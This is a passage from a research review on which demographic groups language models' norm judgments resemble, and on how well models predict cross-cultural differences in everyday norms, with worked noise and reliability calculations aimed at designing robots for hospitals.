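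A correlation of 0.8 between students and non-students is therefore enough to produce the published figure. Much weaker correlations come close:

| Correlation between students and non-students | Students and full sample, 70% students | Students and full sample, 80% students |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

If 90% of the sample were students, the correlation would be 0.99 even if the two groups' averages were completely unrelated.

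The right value of p is uncertain. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* doesn't give the student share in the 54 societies, and it may well be above 70%, since the researchers selected those societies for having plenty of student answers. The paper reports that 55% of all participants were students and 23.5% were not, but it doesn't have this information for the other 21.5%.

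Sampling noise, however, can lower the correlations even when norms are identical. A typical scenario had 54 ratings per society, or about 38 from students and 16 from others if 70% of the raters were students. Eriksson and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the variation between societies in the full-sample averages is noise. Under those conditions, students and non-students with exactly the same norms would show a correlation of only about 0.65, and students and the full sample would correlate at about 0.96. A correlation of 0.98 is therefore compatible with both identical norms and quite different ones.

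A correlation across societies also cannot detect a difference that is the same everywhere. If students in every society rated eating on a bus one point more acceptable than non-students did, the two groups' ratings would correlate perfectly. In a sample that is 70% students, the full-sample average would be only 0.3 points below the students' average, which would hide most of the gap. For a robot that works in one country, this kind of difference may matter more than how countries rank.

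The main conclusion that Eriksson and colleagues draw from the analysis holds despite these problems. They asked whether the models predicted cultural differences poorly because the prompts asked about people in general while the survey mostly reached students. Suppose students and non-students correlate at only 0.5. A model with perfect knowledge of the non-students would then score 0.5 against the students, well above GPT-5's 0.28. The mismatch can't account for most of the model's error unless the two groups have very little in common. The 0.98 is little evidence of whether students can stand in for the patients or cleaners who meet a robot.

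### Age, education and experience with robots

Students differ from the public in several ways, including age and education. In Hanel and Vione's data, students were 22 years old on average and members of the public were 43, a gap of 2.74 standard deviations. The gap in education was much smaller, at 0.68 standard deviations. Hanel and Vione point out that they cannot separate the effects of age and education in their data, though the larger age gap might make age seem the more likely cause of any disagreement between the groups.

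Some evidence on human behaviour roughly separates the effect of being a student from the effect of being Western. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which people decide how much of a sum to give to a stranger. American first-year students gave 32% on average, while non-student adults in Missouri gave 47%. Offers in such games rise during the university years and level off at around age 24, and trust levels off closer to 30. This looks like an effect of age, which a sample of people in their thirties would largely avoid.

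Adults with and without a university education also differ. In studies that Henrich and colleagues review, university-educated Americans reason about morality almost entirely in terms of individual autonomy, while other Americans also appeal to community and religion. University-educated Americans also feel less pressure to conform. Recruiting older graduates instead of students would not remove these differences. They could matter for a robot in a hospital or care home, where people who think in terms of duties to a group may object more strongly if it interrupts a prayer or addresses an older patient informally.

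Experience with robots is the participant characteristic most specific to this field, but researchers rarely report it. Of the 827 studies that Seaborn and colleagues reviewed, 147 reported how familiar participants were with robots. Seventy-one gave participants' field of study or technical background, and 50 of those included engineers, computer scientists or others with technical training. The reviewers conclude that such people dominate robot samples. This is plausible where laboratories recruit people who work nearby, but the 71 studies are less than a tenth of those reviewed.

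Technical knowledge could make norm judgments of robots either more lenient or stricter. An engineering student who sees a robot stop in the middle of a corridor may guess that it is recalculating its route, and forgive it. The same student may be less patient with a robot that makes an avoidable mistake. Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues found no link between attitudes to robots and preferred responses, but this doesn't settle whether technical knowledge affects judgments, because an attitude to robots is not the same as experience with them.

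Researchers who want to compare groups of participants often can't recruit enough people from the rarer groups. *The Influence of Demographic Variation on the Perception of Industrial Robot Movements* (2024) describes a study that recruited 1,027 people through Prolific and compared them by age, location and affinity for technology. Of the 930 people in the analysis, 457 reported a high affinity for technology and only 42 a low one, so the researchers had to merge the low group with the 431 people in the middle. They also left out participants from South America, Asia and Australia because there were too few of them. More than half of the sample was 30 or younger. Recruiting online instead of on campus therefore doesn't guarantee many older participants or many with a low affinity for technology.

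Researchers can recruit older people. For *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026), a survey about a cleaning robot in Germany and Japan, researchers recruited participants through a commercial panel, social media and email. Of the 345 people in the final sample, 95 were 60 or older.

Comparing students with workers of the same age would mainly show the effect of education, comparing young graduates with old ones the effect of age, and comparing engineering students with history students the effect of technical experience. For everyday norms between humans, researchers could make the first comparison with the existing 90-society data, which include age and, for most participants, student status. For robot norms, they would have to collect the ratings first.

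## Which groups language models resemble

If a reference sample consists mostly of young graduates, a model that answers like a young graduate will get a high agreement score. Several teams have tested whether language models resemble some groups more than others. Their questions cover political opinions, norms between humans, and how polite or offensive a text is, but not norms for robots.

### How to measure resemblance

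*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduces OpinionQA, a collection of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. OpinionQA also records which of 60 groups the respondents belonged to, such as Democrats, people over 65 or people earning less than $30,000 a year.

A language model produces text by giving each possible next word a probability, so the researchers could show it a question and read the probability of each answer. If a model gave one answer a probability of 30%, they treated it like a group in which 30% of people chose that answer.

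They then measured how far the model's answers were from each group's. Suppose a survey asks how comfortable people would be with a robot delivering meals on a hospital ward:

| Answer (all figures invented) | Model | Aged 18 to 29 | Aged 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very comfortable | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Somewhat comfortable | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Not very comfortable | 15% | 20% | 30% |
| Not at all comfortable | 5% | 10% | 20% |

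Turning the model's answers into the older group's requires moving 20 percentage points from "very" to "somewhat". "Somewhat" then has 70%, compared with 40% in the older group, so 30 points move on to "not very". "Not very" then has 45%, and 15 of those points move on to "not at all". The distance is 0.20 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.65 steps. The same procedure gives 0.20 steps for the younger group.

The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3 steps, when everyone in one group picks the first answer and everyone in the other picks the last. Santurkar and colleagues therefore define resemblance as

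1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the distance and N is the number of answers, and average it over all the questions. The invented model scores about 0.78 with the older group and 0.93 with the younger one. Unlike a count of exact matches, this score gives credit for near misses. If everyone in a group is very comfortable with the robot, a model that answers "somewhat" does better than one that answers "not at all".

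A model can also score high by being vague. One that picked among the four answers at random would score 0.93 with the older group, because that group's answers are fairly evenly divided. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) ranked 66 countries and regions by resemblance to the model OLMo 3.1. Mongolia came second, although the model had seen virtually no Mongolian text. Mongolians' answers were almost evenly divided among the options, which puts them close to any model that spreads its answers evenly.

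### What the first studies found

Santurkar and colleagues tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all older than GPT-4. People over 65, widowed people and people who often attend religious services had low scores with every model. Many widowed people are over 65, so the first two groups overlap. All 60 groups, even the least typical, were closer to the American public as a whole than any of the models was.

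Some of the models had learned only from internet text, while others had also been trained on human feedback, in which people write or rate example answers. OpenAI's davinci, which had no feedback training, scored 0.801 with people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 with people earning $100,000 or more. The order reversed for text-davinci-003, which had feedback training, with scores of 0.692 and 0.708. Each group's score fell by much more than the gap between the groups, partly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on one answer, and large groups of people are rarely so unanimous.

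Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) asked about norms more directly in *NLPositionality*. On a website where volunteers take part in studies to learn about themselves, 612 people rated 300 social situations, such as telling a woman what to do, from very bad to very good. The researchers took the situations from Social Chemistry, a collection of norms between humans, and chose only ones that its annotators had expected to split the public about evenly. GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.74 with the average ratings of people from English-speaking countries, but at only 0.47 with those of people from Latin America.

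The paper concludes that models and datasets lean towards Western, White, college-educated and younger people, but its figures only partly fit this. GPT-4 also correlated at 0.74 with people from a group of East Asian countries that includes China and Japan. It correlated at 0.72 with Muslims and 0.73 with Christians, but at 0.47 with people from a group of mostly African and Muslim-majority countries.

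Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, tested 11 somewhat later models, including GPT-4o, on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry. One rule is that it is good to be patient. The human answers came from 100 Americans on MTurk, 50 of whom judged each rule. Both people and models estimated what share of people would agree with the rule, so this study used a prediction prompt.

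Nine of the 11 models agreed most closely with people aged 18 to 29, and the other two with people in their thirties. Eight agreed most closely with people earning $75,000 to $100,000, and three, including GPT-4o, with people earning less than $30,000. The paper reports that models agree more closely with younger, higher-income people, but the evidence is weak. Only 11 of the annotators were 50 or older, so five or six of them judged a typical rule, and only 15 annotators earned $75,000 to $100,000. The paper doesn't test whether the differences between groups could be due to chance. The annotators as a whole agreed with each other no more than would be expected by chance.

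### How much of the gap could be noise

In the study by Santy and colleagues, the seemingly large gap between 0.74 and 0.47 is based on very different amounts of data for the two groups. People from English-speaking countries supplied 8,289 ratings, or about 28 per situation, while people from Latin America supplied 281, fewer than one per situation on average. The study asked each volunteer for 25 ratings, so those 281 may have come from little more than a dozen people.

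Noise in averages of so few ratings lowers their correlation with a model's answers, even if the model fits both groups equally well. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in a group's average ratings that is not noise from having asked few people. If a single person's ratings have reliability ρ, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k people's ratings:

R = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

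Noise then multiplies the correlation by √R. Santy and colleagues don't report ρ, but they report how much the people in each group agreed with each other, corrected for chance. In our own calculations below, we use these agreement values, 0.51 for English-speaking countries and 0.33 for Latin America, as rough estimates of ρ.

For the English-speaking countries,

R = 28 × 0.51 / (1 + 27 × 0.51) ≈ 0.97,

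so noise hardly matters, and without it the correlation would be about 0.75. Suppose GPT-4 fits Latin Americans exactly as well, and each situation has one Latin American rating. R is then 0.33, and the correlation should be 0.75 × √0.33 ≈ 0.43. The published figure of 0.47 is slightly higher than that, so noise could account for the whole gap.

However, the ratings probably covered fewer situations than this assumes, because the website deliberately showed volunteers some situations that other people from their group had already rated. The published p-values confirm this. A p-value depends on the size of a correlation and the number of situations behind it, and all three p-values for people from Latin America on this task point to about 55 situations, with 5.1 ratings each. R is then about 0.72, and the expected correlation is 0.75 × √0.72 ≈ 0.64.

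On this estimate, noise in the averages explains 0.10 of the 0.27 gap. The other 0.17 could be due to which situations the volunteers happened to see, because the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.47 over 55 situations runs from about 0.23 to 0.65. The real uncertainty is greater because so few people gave ratings.

The same method can check other comparisons in the study. The last column shows the correlation we would expect if GPT-4 fitted both groups equally well:

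| Group | Ratings per situation | GPT-4's correlation | Comparison group and its correlation | Expected with noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lived longest in Latin America | 5.1 | 0.47 | Lived longest in English-speaking countries, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Live in Latin America now | 2.5 | 0.59 | Live in English-speaking countries now, 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Native language other than English | 8.9 | 0.64 | Native English speakers, 0.71 | 0.67 |
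| Aged 30 to 40 | 3.3 | 0.61 | Aged 20 to 30, 0.70 | 0.64 |

Apart from the first row, the gaps are 0.03 or less. The study is therefore only weak evidence that GPT-4's judgments resembled one of these groups' more than another's, though it doesn't show that they resembled every group's equally.

A team that wants to compare a robot's model with nurses and with patients can use the formula to plan its sample sizes. To reach a reliability of 0.9, an average needs about 9 ratings per behaviour if single-person reliability is 0.51, and about 18 if it is 0.33. The group whose members disagree more with each other therefore needs more people. Recruiting equal numbers from both groups would make the model appear to match that group less well.

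### Newer models

Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, ran a larger test on 23 models that anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, Ministral, OLMo and Qwen families. They compared the models with 971 people who had rated emails for politeness, Reddit comments for offensiveness, or tweets for intimacy. They used the same kind of resemblance score as Santurkar and colleagues, and did not tell the models whose view to take.

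Nearly all the models resembled White raters more than Black or Asian ones. Every model resembled people whose highest qualification was a college degree more than people with less education or a graduate degree. The models resembled men and women equally.

Models trained only on text were generally closest to the oldest raters, aged 60 to 69, while most models further trained to follow instructions (*tuned* models) were closest to the youngest, aged 18 to 24.

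Among tuned models, the average gap between White and Black raters was 0.047, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the answers by one step on a five-point scale. There were fewer Black raters, so noise alone could have produced a gap. When Occhipinti and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal numbers of raters, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for tuned models and most others.

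Earlier tests of commercial models produced partly similar results. Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024), in *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, used some of the same ratings with GPT-4o and Claude. Those models' ratings were also furthest from those of Black raters and showed no difference between men and women.

In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024) tested whether such patterns hold across datasets. They compared GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash with about 220,000 human ratings of offensive language or hate speech from five collections. Only the gap between White and Black raters appeared in all five. The models were closer to women in four collections and to men in the fifth, though some of these differences could be due to chance. They were closer to White than to Hispanic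 raters in two collections, and closer to Hispanic raters in a third.

Alipour and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model would give the same label as a particular person. Gender and ethnicity barely helped, with a measure of fit of 0.015. The fit rose to 0.213 when they added how difficult the text was, how readily the person took offence, and how closely the person agreed with others of the same gender or ethnicity. Agreement within the group is related to the noise problem, because a model can't closely match the average of a group whose members disagree.

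The Latin American gap also looks different in later work. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) found that models' opinions were closest to those of English- or Spanish-speaking countries, including Chile.

The gap between White and Black Americans has the most support, and the lean towards college graduates is consistent within the one large study that measured it. Results for age and income vary between models, and there is little sign of a consistent gender lean. Most of this evidence concerns offensive text, where experience of racism plausibly matters more than in judging whether a robot should wait behind a moving bed. The tests also leave out the strongest commercial models of 2026.

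### Where the resemblance comes from

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Santurkar and colleagues found that the text-only models from two companies resembled similar groups, particularly people with lower incomes, political moderates, Protestants and Catholics. They suggest this is because the models all learned from snapshots of the internet, and so from similar pools of writers. In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, the gap between White and Black raters was larger in text-only models (0.089) than in tuned ones (0.047), so it must arise before anyone trains the model on feedback. Later training seems to reduce it.

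Text alone doesn't explain why models would lean towards young people and high earners, since the text-only models in these two studies mostly leaned the other way. The people who supply the feedback are a more likely cause. OpenAI's tuned models resembled liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans. Santurkar and colleagues note that this roughly fits OpenAI's description of its feedback workers, who were mostly young, Southeast Asian or White, and college-educated, with almost none over 65. But the match is only suggestive, because OpenAI has not published who supplied the feedback for the models it sold.

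The best evidence that later training matters comes from the 11 pairs of models in the study by Occhipinti and colleagues. Each pair consists of a text-only model and a tuned version of the same family and size, so the usual shift from resembling the oldest raters to resembling the youngest must come from the tuning. This doesn't show that the feedback workers' own views are responsible, because tuning also changes the style of a model's answers and makes the model more confident, and developers give workers written instructions on which answers to prefer.

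Developers' choices are the third proposed cause. Santy and colleagues argue that researchers' backgrounds influence which languages they work in, which texts they collect and whose datasets they use. This is plausible, but the study doesn't vary any of these choices while holding the others fixed. Santurkar and colleagues' results provide some indirect evidence. AI21's tuned model still resembled the same groups as the text-only models, while OpenAI's tuned models did not. So human feedback doesn't always make models resemble the same groups, and how each company collected or used it probably matters.

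### What a model answers and what it knows

A model's own answers can resemble one group's even when the model can predict that another group would answer differently. For example, a hospital robot's model might judge it fine to enter a patient's room when the door is ajar, but estimate, if asked, that 60% of patients would object. The robot would normally act on the model's own judgment, which matches the minority view.

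Liu and colleagues measured this difference in three models using questions from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the answer a model was most likely to give with the answer it gave the highest percentage when asked how the answers would be distributed. With no country named, the two differed on 32% to 44% of questions. When the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical person from a particular country, the two differed on 37% of questions on average.

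When a country was named, the written percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 for similarity to people's answers, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the models' own answers. Most of this advantage came from the percentages being spread more evenly across the options, as people's answers are. When Liu and colleagues checked only the top answer, the two methods were about equally accurate. A developer who tests a model's written percentages could therefore credit it with knowledge that the robot never uses.

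Naming the group in the prompt might seem an easy way to correct a model's lean. Occhipinti and colleagues tried this by asking models to judge a text as, for example, a Black person or a woman would. They compared the resulting change in the model's ratings with how much that group's ratings really differed from everyone's average, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Group and task | Group's real difference | Change in tuned models' ratings |
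|---|---|---|
| Black raters, offensiveness | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women, offensiveness | +0.003 | +0.039 |
| Asian raters, politeness | −0.027 | +0.029 |

The models' answers exaggerated one difference, showed another that did not exist, and reversed the third. On average, a tuned model's answers were less like those of Black raters when it was asked to answer as a Black person than when it was given no instruction. Text-only models did better, and their answers moved at least slightly towards those of every group.

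Models can also vary their answers too little when asked to represent different people. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, gave GPT-4o mini, Llama 4 and Qwen 3 descriptions of real survey respondents. The models tended to express the same viewpoint whatever the person's sex, education or religion. Wang, Shan and Ku (2026), in *Necessary for What?*, tested 14 models, among them GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Haiku 5.5. They supplied much more information about each person, including 15 facts and eight earlier answers. Overall, the models preserved differences between groups in circumstances such as savings and debts, but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes. Expectations about how a robot should behave are closer to attitudes than to savings, so mentioning elderly patients in a prompt may not produce the judgments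 those patients would make.

Even a model that predicts a group's average answers may not capture how those answers are related. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of making a model represent a group: describing the group in the prompt and training the model on text by its members. Training came closer to people's answers on individual questions, but neither method reproduced which opinions tend to go together. For example, the hospital patients who want a robot to announce itself may be the same ones who want it to stay out of their rooms. A model could predict the average for each preference correctly without predicting that the same patients hold both.

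### When the model and the sample lean the same way

A high agreement score can mean that a model has learned what people in general expect of a robot, or that the model and the reference sample lean towards the same group. The score alone isn't enough to tell which.

Let W be the average rating that people on a hospital ward give some behaviour, and let the reference sample's average be W + d, so d is the sample's lean relative to the ward. Write the model's rating as W + cd + e, where c is the share of the sample's lean that the model has too, and e is the model's own error. Then

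model − sample = e − (1 − c)d,

model − ward = e + cd.

Suppose the sample rates the behaviour 2 points higher than the ward does, and two models each have an error of 0.3 points of their own:

| Invented model | Share of the lean (c) | Distance from the sample | Distance from the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

A developer who has only the sample's ratings would choose model A, although model B would suit the ward much better. Recruiting more people of the same kind wouldn't help, because the developer would only measure the same bias more precisely.

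The human judgments in existing datasets lean toward the views of particular groups. Santy and colleagues report that the Social Chemistry annotators were largely White, college-educated American women in their thirties. The dataset's labels correlated at 0.76 with the ratings of native English speakers and at 0.62 with those of other people. By the same calculation as before, noise alone would lower the correlation for other people only to about 0.72, which is above its 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.54 to 0.69. So the labels appear to fit native English speakers better, even though GPT-4's answers showed hardly any such gap. A model whose judgments resembled the annotators' would have an advantage in any test that used these labels as the standard.

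Some of the agreement between models and human raters may come from memorization. Occhipinti and colleagues note that the ratings they used are public, and that models would look more like the raters if their training text had included those ratings. Any agreement that came from memorization would disappear with new people or new situations.

Robot studies often recruit students or online respondents, and tuned models seem to resemble college-educated people most, so the studies and the models may lean the same way. But this matters only where groups disagree about the robot (where d is not zero in the formula). Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues found no significant link between personal characteristics and preferred robot responses. If that holds for other people and behaviours, any shared lean may be small.

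A developer can check whether the model and the reference sample lean toward the same group by splitting the sample by age or education and scoring the model against each part, as long as the judgments in each part are similarly reliable. If the model fits graduates better than non-graduates, its overall score depends partly on how many graduates took part. Splitting the sample can't show how well the model fits people missing from it. The oldest participants in the studies by Galarnyk and colleagues and by Occhipinti and colleagues were 69, and many hospital patients are older.

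## Differences between societies

A company that sells the same robot in several countries needs to know whether people's expectations of it differ between those countries, and whether a language model can predict the differences. Most of the evidence on both questions is about norms between humans, and the best of it comes from one very large survey.

### What 90 societies agree on

*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* reports the Global Study of Everyday Norms, in which 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate different behaviours are in different situations. The 150 scenarios combine 15 behaviours, such as singing, arguing and using a mobile phone, with 10 situations, such as a library, a bus and a funeral. People answered on a six-point scale, which the researchers coded from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate).

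Local researchers recruited the convenience samples, mostly students, through email, social media or survey companies. Each scenario received between 1 and 217 ratings per society. To satisfy local ethics committees, researchers left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait. The survey therefore has no ratings of kissing from two countries where people might well judge it strictly.

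The main finding of Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* is that societies agree about a great deal, and that norms vary much more between situations than between societies. For example, people all over the world think it is fine to listen to music on headphones in the street but not at a funeral.

The smaller differences between societies lie in how much it matters to people that a behaviour is, for example, vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. When the researchers asked some participants what someone who disapproved of a behaviour would see as the main problem with it, the answers were similar everywhere. When they split the societies into two halves by their moral values, the halves' answers correlated at 0.96 for vulgarity and 0.92 for inconsiderateness.

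The measure of moral values consisted of nine dilemmas, such as whether it is better to cause someone pain or to be disloyal to one's kin. Sweden scored highest on putting individuals before group loyalty and tradition, and Ethiopia scored lowest. Societies with higher scores were more permissive overall, and the scores account for 57% of the variation in overall permissiveness. These societies were especially tolerant of vulgar behaviour but relatively strict about behaviour that disturbs others.

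If norms for robots follow the same pattern, people in places like Sweden might be most bothered by a delivery cart that beeps beside sleeping patients, while people in places like Ethiopia might object most to a robot that helps patients undress. This is only a guess, since the survey had no questions about robots.

Differences between samples can also be mistaken for differences between societies. Some sites gave students course credit, for example, while others paid people or gave them vouchers. The researchers checked their samples against nationally representative surveys and found that societies' averages correlated at 0.85 for belief in God and 0.73 for views on abortion, divorce and homosexuality. These correlations are reassuring about values, which differ a lot between societies. Everyday norms differ less, so the same sampling flaws could account for a larger share of their differences.

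### Can models predict the differences?

Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the average rating that people from a named society would give each scenario in the survey. They tested whether the predictions differed between societies as much as the survey averages did, and whether the models could identify which societies were stricter.

An invented example shows why these need separate measures. Suppose people in four countries rate how appropriate it is for a hospital robot to announce its arrival aloud, and two models predict the averages:

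| Country (all ratings invented) | Survey | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 0.15 | −0.6 |
| 4 | −0.6 | −0.15 | 0.6 |

The first measure, which Eriksson and colleagues call compression, compares the spread of the predictions across societies with the spread of the survey averages:

compression = SD(model) / SD(survey),

where SD is the standard deviation. The second measure is the correlation between the two sets of numbers across societies. Model A has a compression of 0.5 and a correlation of 1, because it puts the countries in the right order but makes them too similar. Model B has a compression of 1 and a correlation of 0. It predicts differences of the right size, but its predictions are useless for telling which countries are stricter.

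The real models had both problems. The first two columns of results average these measures over the 150 scenarios:

| Model | Compression | Correlation across societies | Correlation across scenarios, within a society | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.85 |

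All four models predicted differences between societies that were less than half their measured size. The predictions had correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 with the measured values, so they account for only about 5% to 11% of the variation between societies. Correcting for sampling noise slightly raises the ratio of predicted to measured differences, to between 0.47 and 0.54, and the correlations, to between 0.26 and 0.40.

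The correlations within a society are much higher because they mostly reflect what all societies have in common. A model could predict the same ratings for every society and still do well in each one, since people everywhere dislike shouting at funerals. A developer who gets a correlation of 0.86 in one country has therefore learned very little about whether the model captures what is distinctive about that country.

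A developer who had the survey's world averages would probably do better to use them for every country than to use any of these models' predictions for a particular one. The models' predictions for a scenario had a standard deviation across societies of 0.25 to 0.29 points, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 points for the survey averages. If those averages follow a bell curve, a society typically differs from the world average by about 0.5 points, whereas the models' errors were 0.68 to 0.93 points. Part of the models' error is general strictness, because their predicted ratings were 0.19 to 0.64 points too low on average.

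The models understated the differences between countries, but this wasn't simply because they avoided extreme numbers. Within a society, their predictions were 1.3 to 1.6 times as spread out across scenarios as people's ratings, so they exaggerated the differences between situations such as a party and a funeral.

Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, found a related problem when GPT-4o wrote norms instead of rating them. The model and people from China, India, Iran and the United States wrote rules about acceptable behavior based on the plots of films from those countries. Other people from the same countries judged the model's rules about as accurate as the human ones, except that the human rules for China scored 0.2 points higher on a five-point scale. But they also judged the model's rules less specific to the culture, and a generic rule can be accurate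 almost anywhere. Naming the country in the prompt made no clear difference. Many of the participants lived in English-speaking countries, so they may have been less sensitive to local detail than people who had never left their home countries.

### Careless answers in the survey

Some of the models' apparent error may come from the survey itself. Suppose a share q of a society's respondents click at random. Random answers average 0 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5, so if attentive people's average is T, the survey's average is

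(1 − q)T.

For a behaviour that attentive people rate −2, the survey average would be −1.8 if 10% of respondents clicked at random and −1.4 if 30% did. Two societies with identical norms but these different rates of random clicking would appear to differ by 0.4 points, and a model could not use knowledge of their norms to predict the gap.

This is a real possibility because the share of people who passed the survey's attention check varied widely between societies. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed, and the averages used to test the models include everyone. Eriksson and colleagues' noise correction compares two halves of each society's sample, so it can't remove a problem that affects both halves equally. People who failed the check didn't necessarily answer everything at random, so the real effect is probably smaller than in this example. The original survey's findings about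 moral values held up when the researchers excluded people who failed. Repeating the test with only the participants who passed would show how much of the models' poor performance is due to careless answers.

### Easier behaviours and easier societies

The models predicted differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. GPT-5's correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but 0.12 for using a mobile phone and 0.07 for talking. The other models did well and poorly on much the same behaviours.

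Eriksson and colleagues found that the models predicted differences between societies more accurately for a behaviour when a larger share of the people who named a problem with it called it vulgar. Large differences are easier to predict than small ones, but vulgarity still correlated with accuracy at 0.48 to 0.54 after the researchers adjusted for the size of the differences. They suggest that people may write more explicitly about kissing in public than about chatting on a bus, which would give models more text to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but the survey covers only 15 behaviours. The pattern is a problem for robots such as hospital delivery robots, which will have to talk, because the models are less accurate on behaviours that are less often called vulgar.

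The researchers also compared the models' errors with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure that combines income, education and life expectancy. After removing each model's general tendency to rate a society too strictly or too leniently, they found smaller errors in more developed societies, with correlations of −0.52 to −0.77. The models seem to have more information about rich countries.

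But more developed societies also tend to have norms closer to the average of other societies, and ratings more spread out between the best and worst behaviours. Both make them easier to predict. The wider spread helps because the models' predictions are too spread out. Suppose a model predicts 2 for one behaviour and −2 for another in every society. Its average error is 0.5 in a society whose ratings are 1.5 and −1.5, but 1.2 in a society whose ratings are 0.8 and −0.8, although its predictions aren't tailored to either society.

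When Eriksson and colleagues adjusted for both characteristics, the relationship with development mostly disappeared. A rise of one standard deviation in development was associated with a change in error of between −0.17 and +0.15 standard deviations, depending on the model. The adjustment is imprecise because development and spread are closely related (r = 0.71). Even if the two characteristics explain the difference, the models' predictions are still worse for people in less developed societies.

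The researchers also calculated how much the models' predictions rose when a society was 1 point more permissive about something than the world average. The predictions rose by only 0.18 to 0.29 points for Western societies and by 0.26 to 0.44 points for Asian societies, which gives no support to the idea that models know Western norms best.

### Naming no country, or asking in the local language

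When no society is named, the models seem to default to their own picture of American norms. Eriksson and colleagues ruled out the explanation that this picture is typical of all the societies. They ranked each model's predictions for the 90 societies by how close they were to the average of the others, and the United States came between 40th and 81st. The answers given without a named society were also close to the models' predictions for Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A robot whose prompt doesn't mention a country may therefore follow a rough idea of the norms in English-speaking countries, wherever it works.

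The researchers tried prompts in the local language in 16 societies. These prompts reduced errors slightly and raised correlations across societies by only 0.04 to 0.12. They also made the predictions more varied, but often not more accurate. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's compression rose from 0.41 to 0.82, close to the right amount of variation, but its correlation rose only from 0.24 to 0.29.

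The researchers also asked the models about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages, to separate the effect of language from that of society. Two of the models followed the surveyed differences more closely when asked in each society's own language than in English, but the other two did not. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, so their norms can be compared within one language. None of the models predicted how those norms differed, in either English or Arabic.

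### Whom should a robot help first?

Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, tested whether models account for differences between countries when they make decisions for a robot. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot has to choose whom to help first. In one, a therapy robot can calm either one distressed person with dementia or three. In others, the robot has to choose between a child and a grandparent who both need comfort at night, or between a chief executive and a homeless patient who both need rehabilitation.

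The nine scenarios cover three kinds of conflict (many or few people, young or old, higher or lower status) in each of three areas (care, education and public services). The researchers gave them to GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which are all old models now. They used English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. They also used four versions of the prompt and ran each combination 100 times, which produced 57,600 decisions.

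The researchers took their standard from the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a fatal crash, rather than asking people about these scenarios. For each type of choice, scores run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference out of 117 to 1 for the country with the strongest. On sparing more people, the United States scores 0.68 and Japan scores 0. Japan's score doesn't mean that people there are indifferent, since people in all four countries preferred on balance to spare the larger group, the young and people of higher status.

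Ng and Kasneci then compared the countries in pairs. A pair counts as right if the model chose the larger group, for example, more often for the country where people prefer it more strongly. The score is Kendall's τ:

τ = (right pairs − wrong pairs) / all pairs.

Four countries make six pairs, so a model that got four pairs right, one wrong and one tied would have a τ of 0.5. Over all 864 pairs in the study, τ was 0.086, so right pairs outnumbered wrong ones by only about 74. Mistral Large did best with 0.315, and the other models scored between −0.05 and 0.07.

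A score near zero can mean that a model got the order wrong about as often as right, or that it treated all the countries alike. GPT-4o often treated them alike. When choosing between many and few people, it made the same choices for all four countries in 10 of the 12 combinations of area and prompt. A model that always helps the larger group agrees with the majority in all four countries but scores 0. Ng and Kasneci acknowledge that ignoring culture doesn't make a decision wrong, but they worry that such a model also ignores how strongly people hold the preference, which could harm smaller groups. Whether a robot should follow a local preference at all is a separate question.

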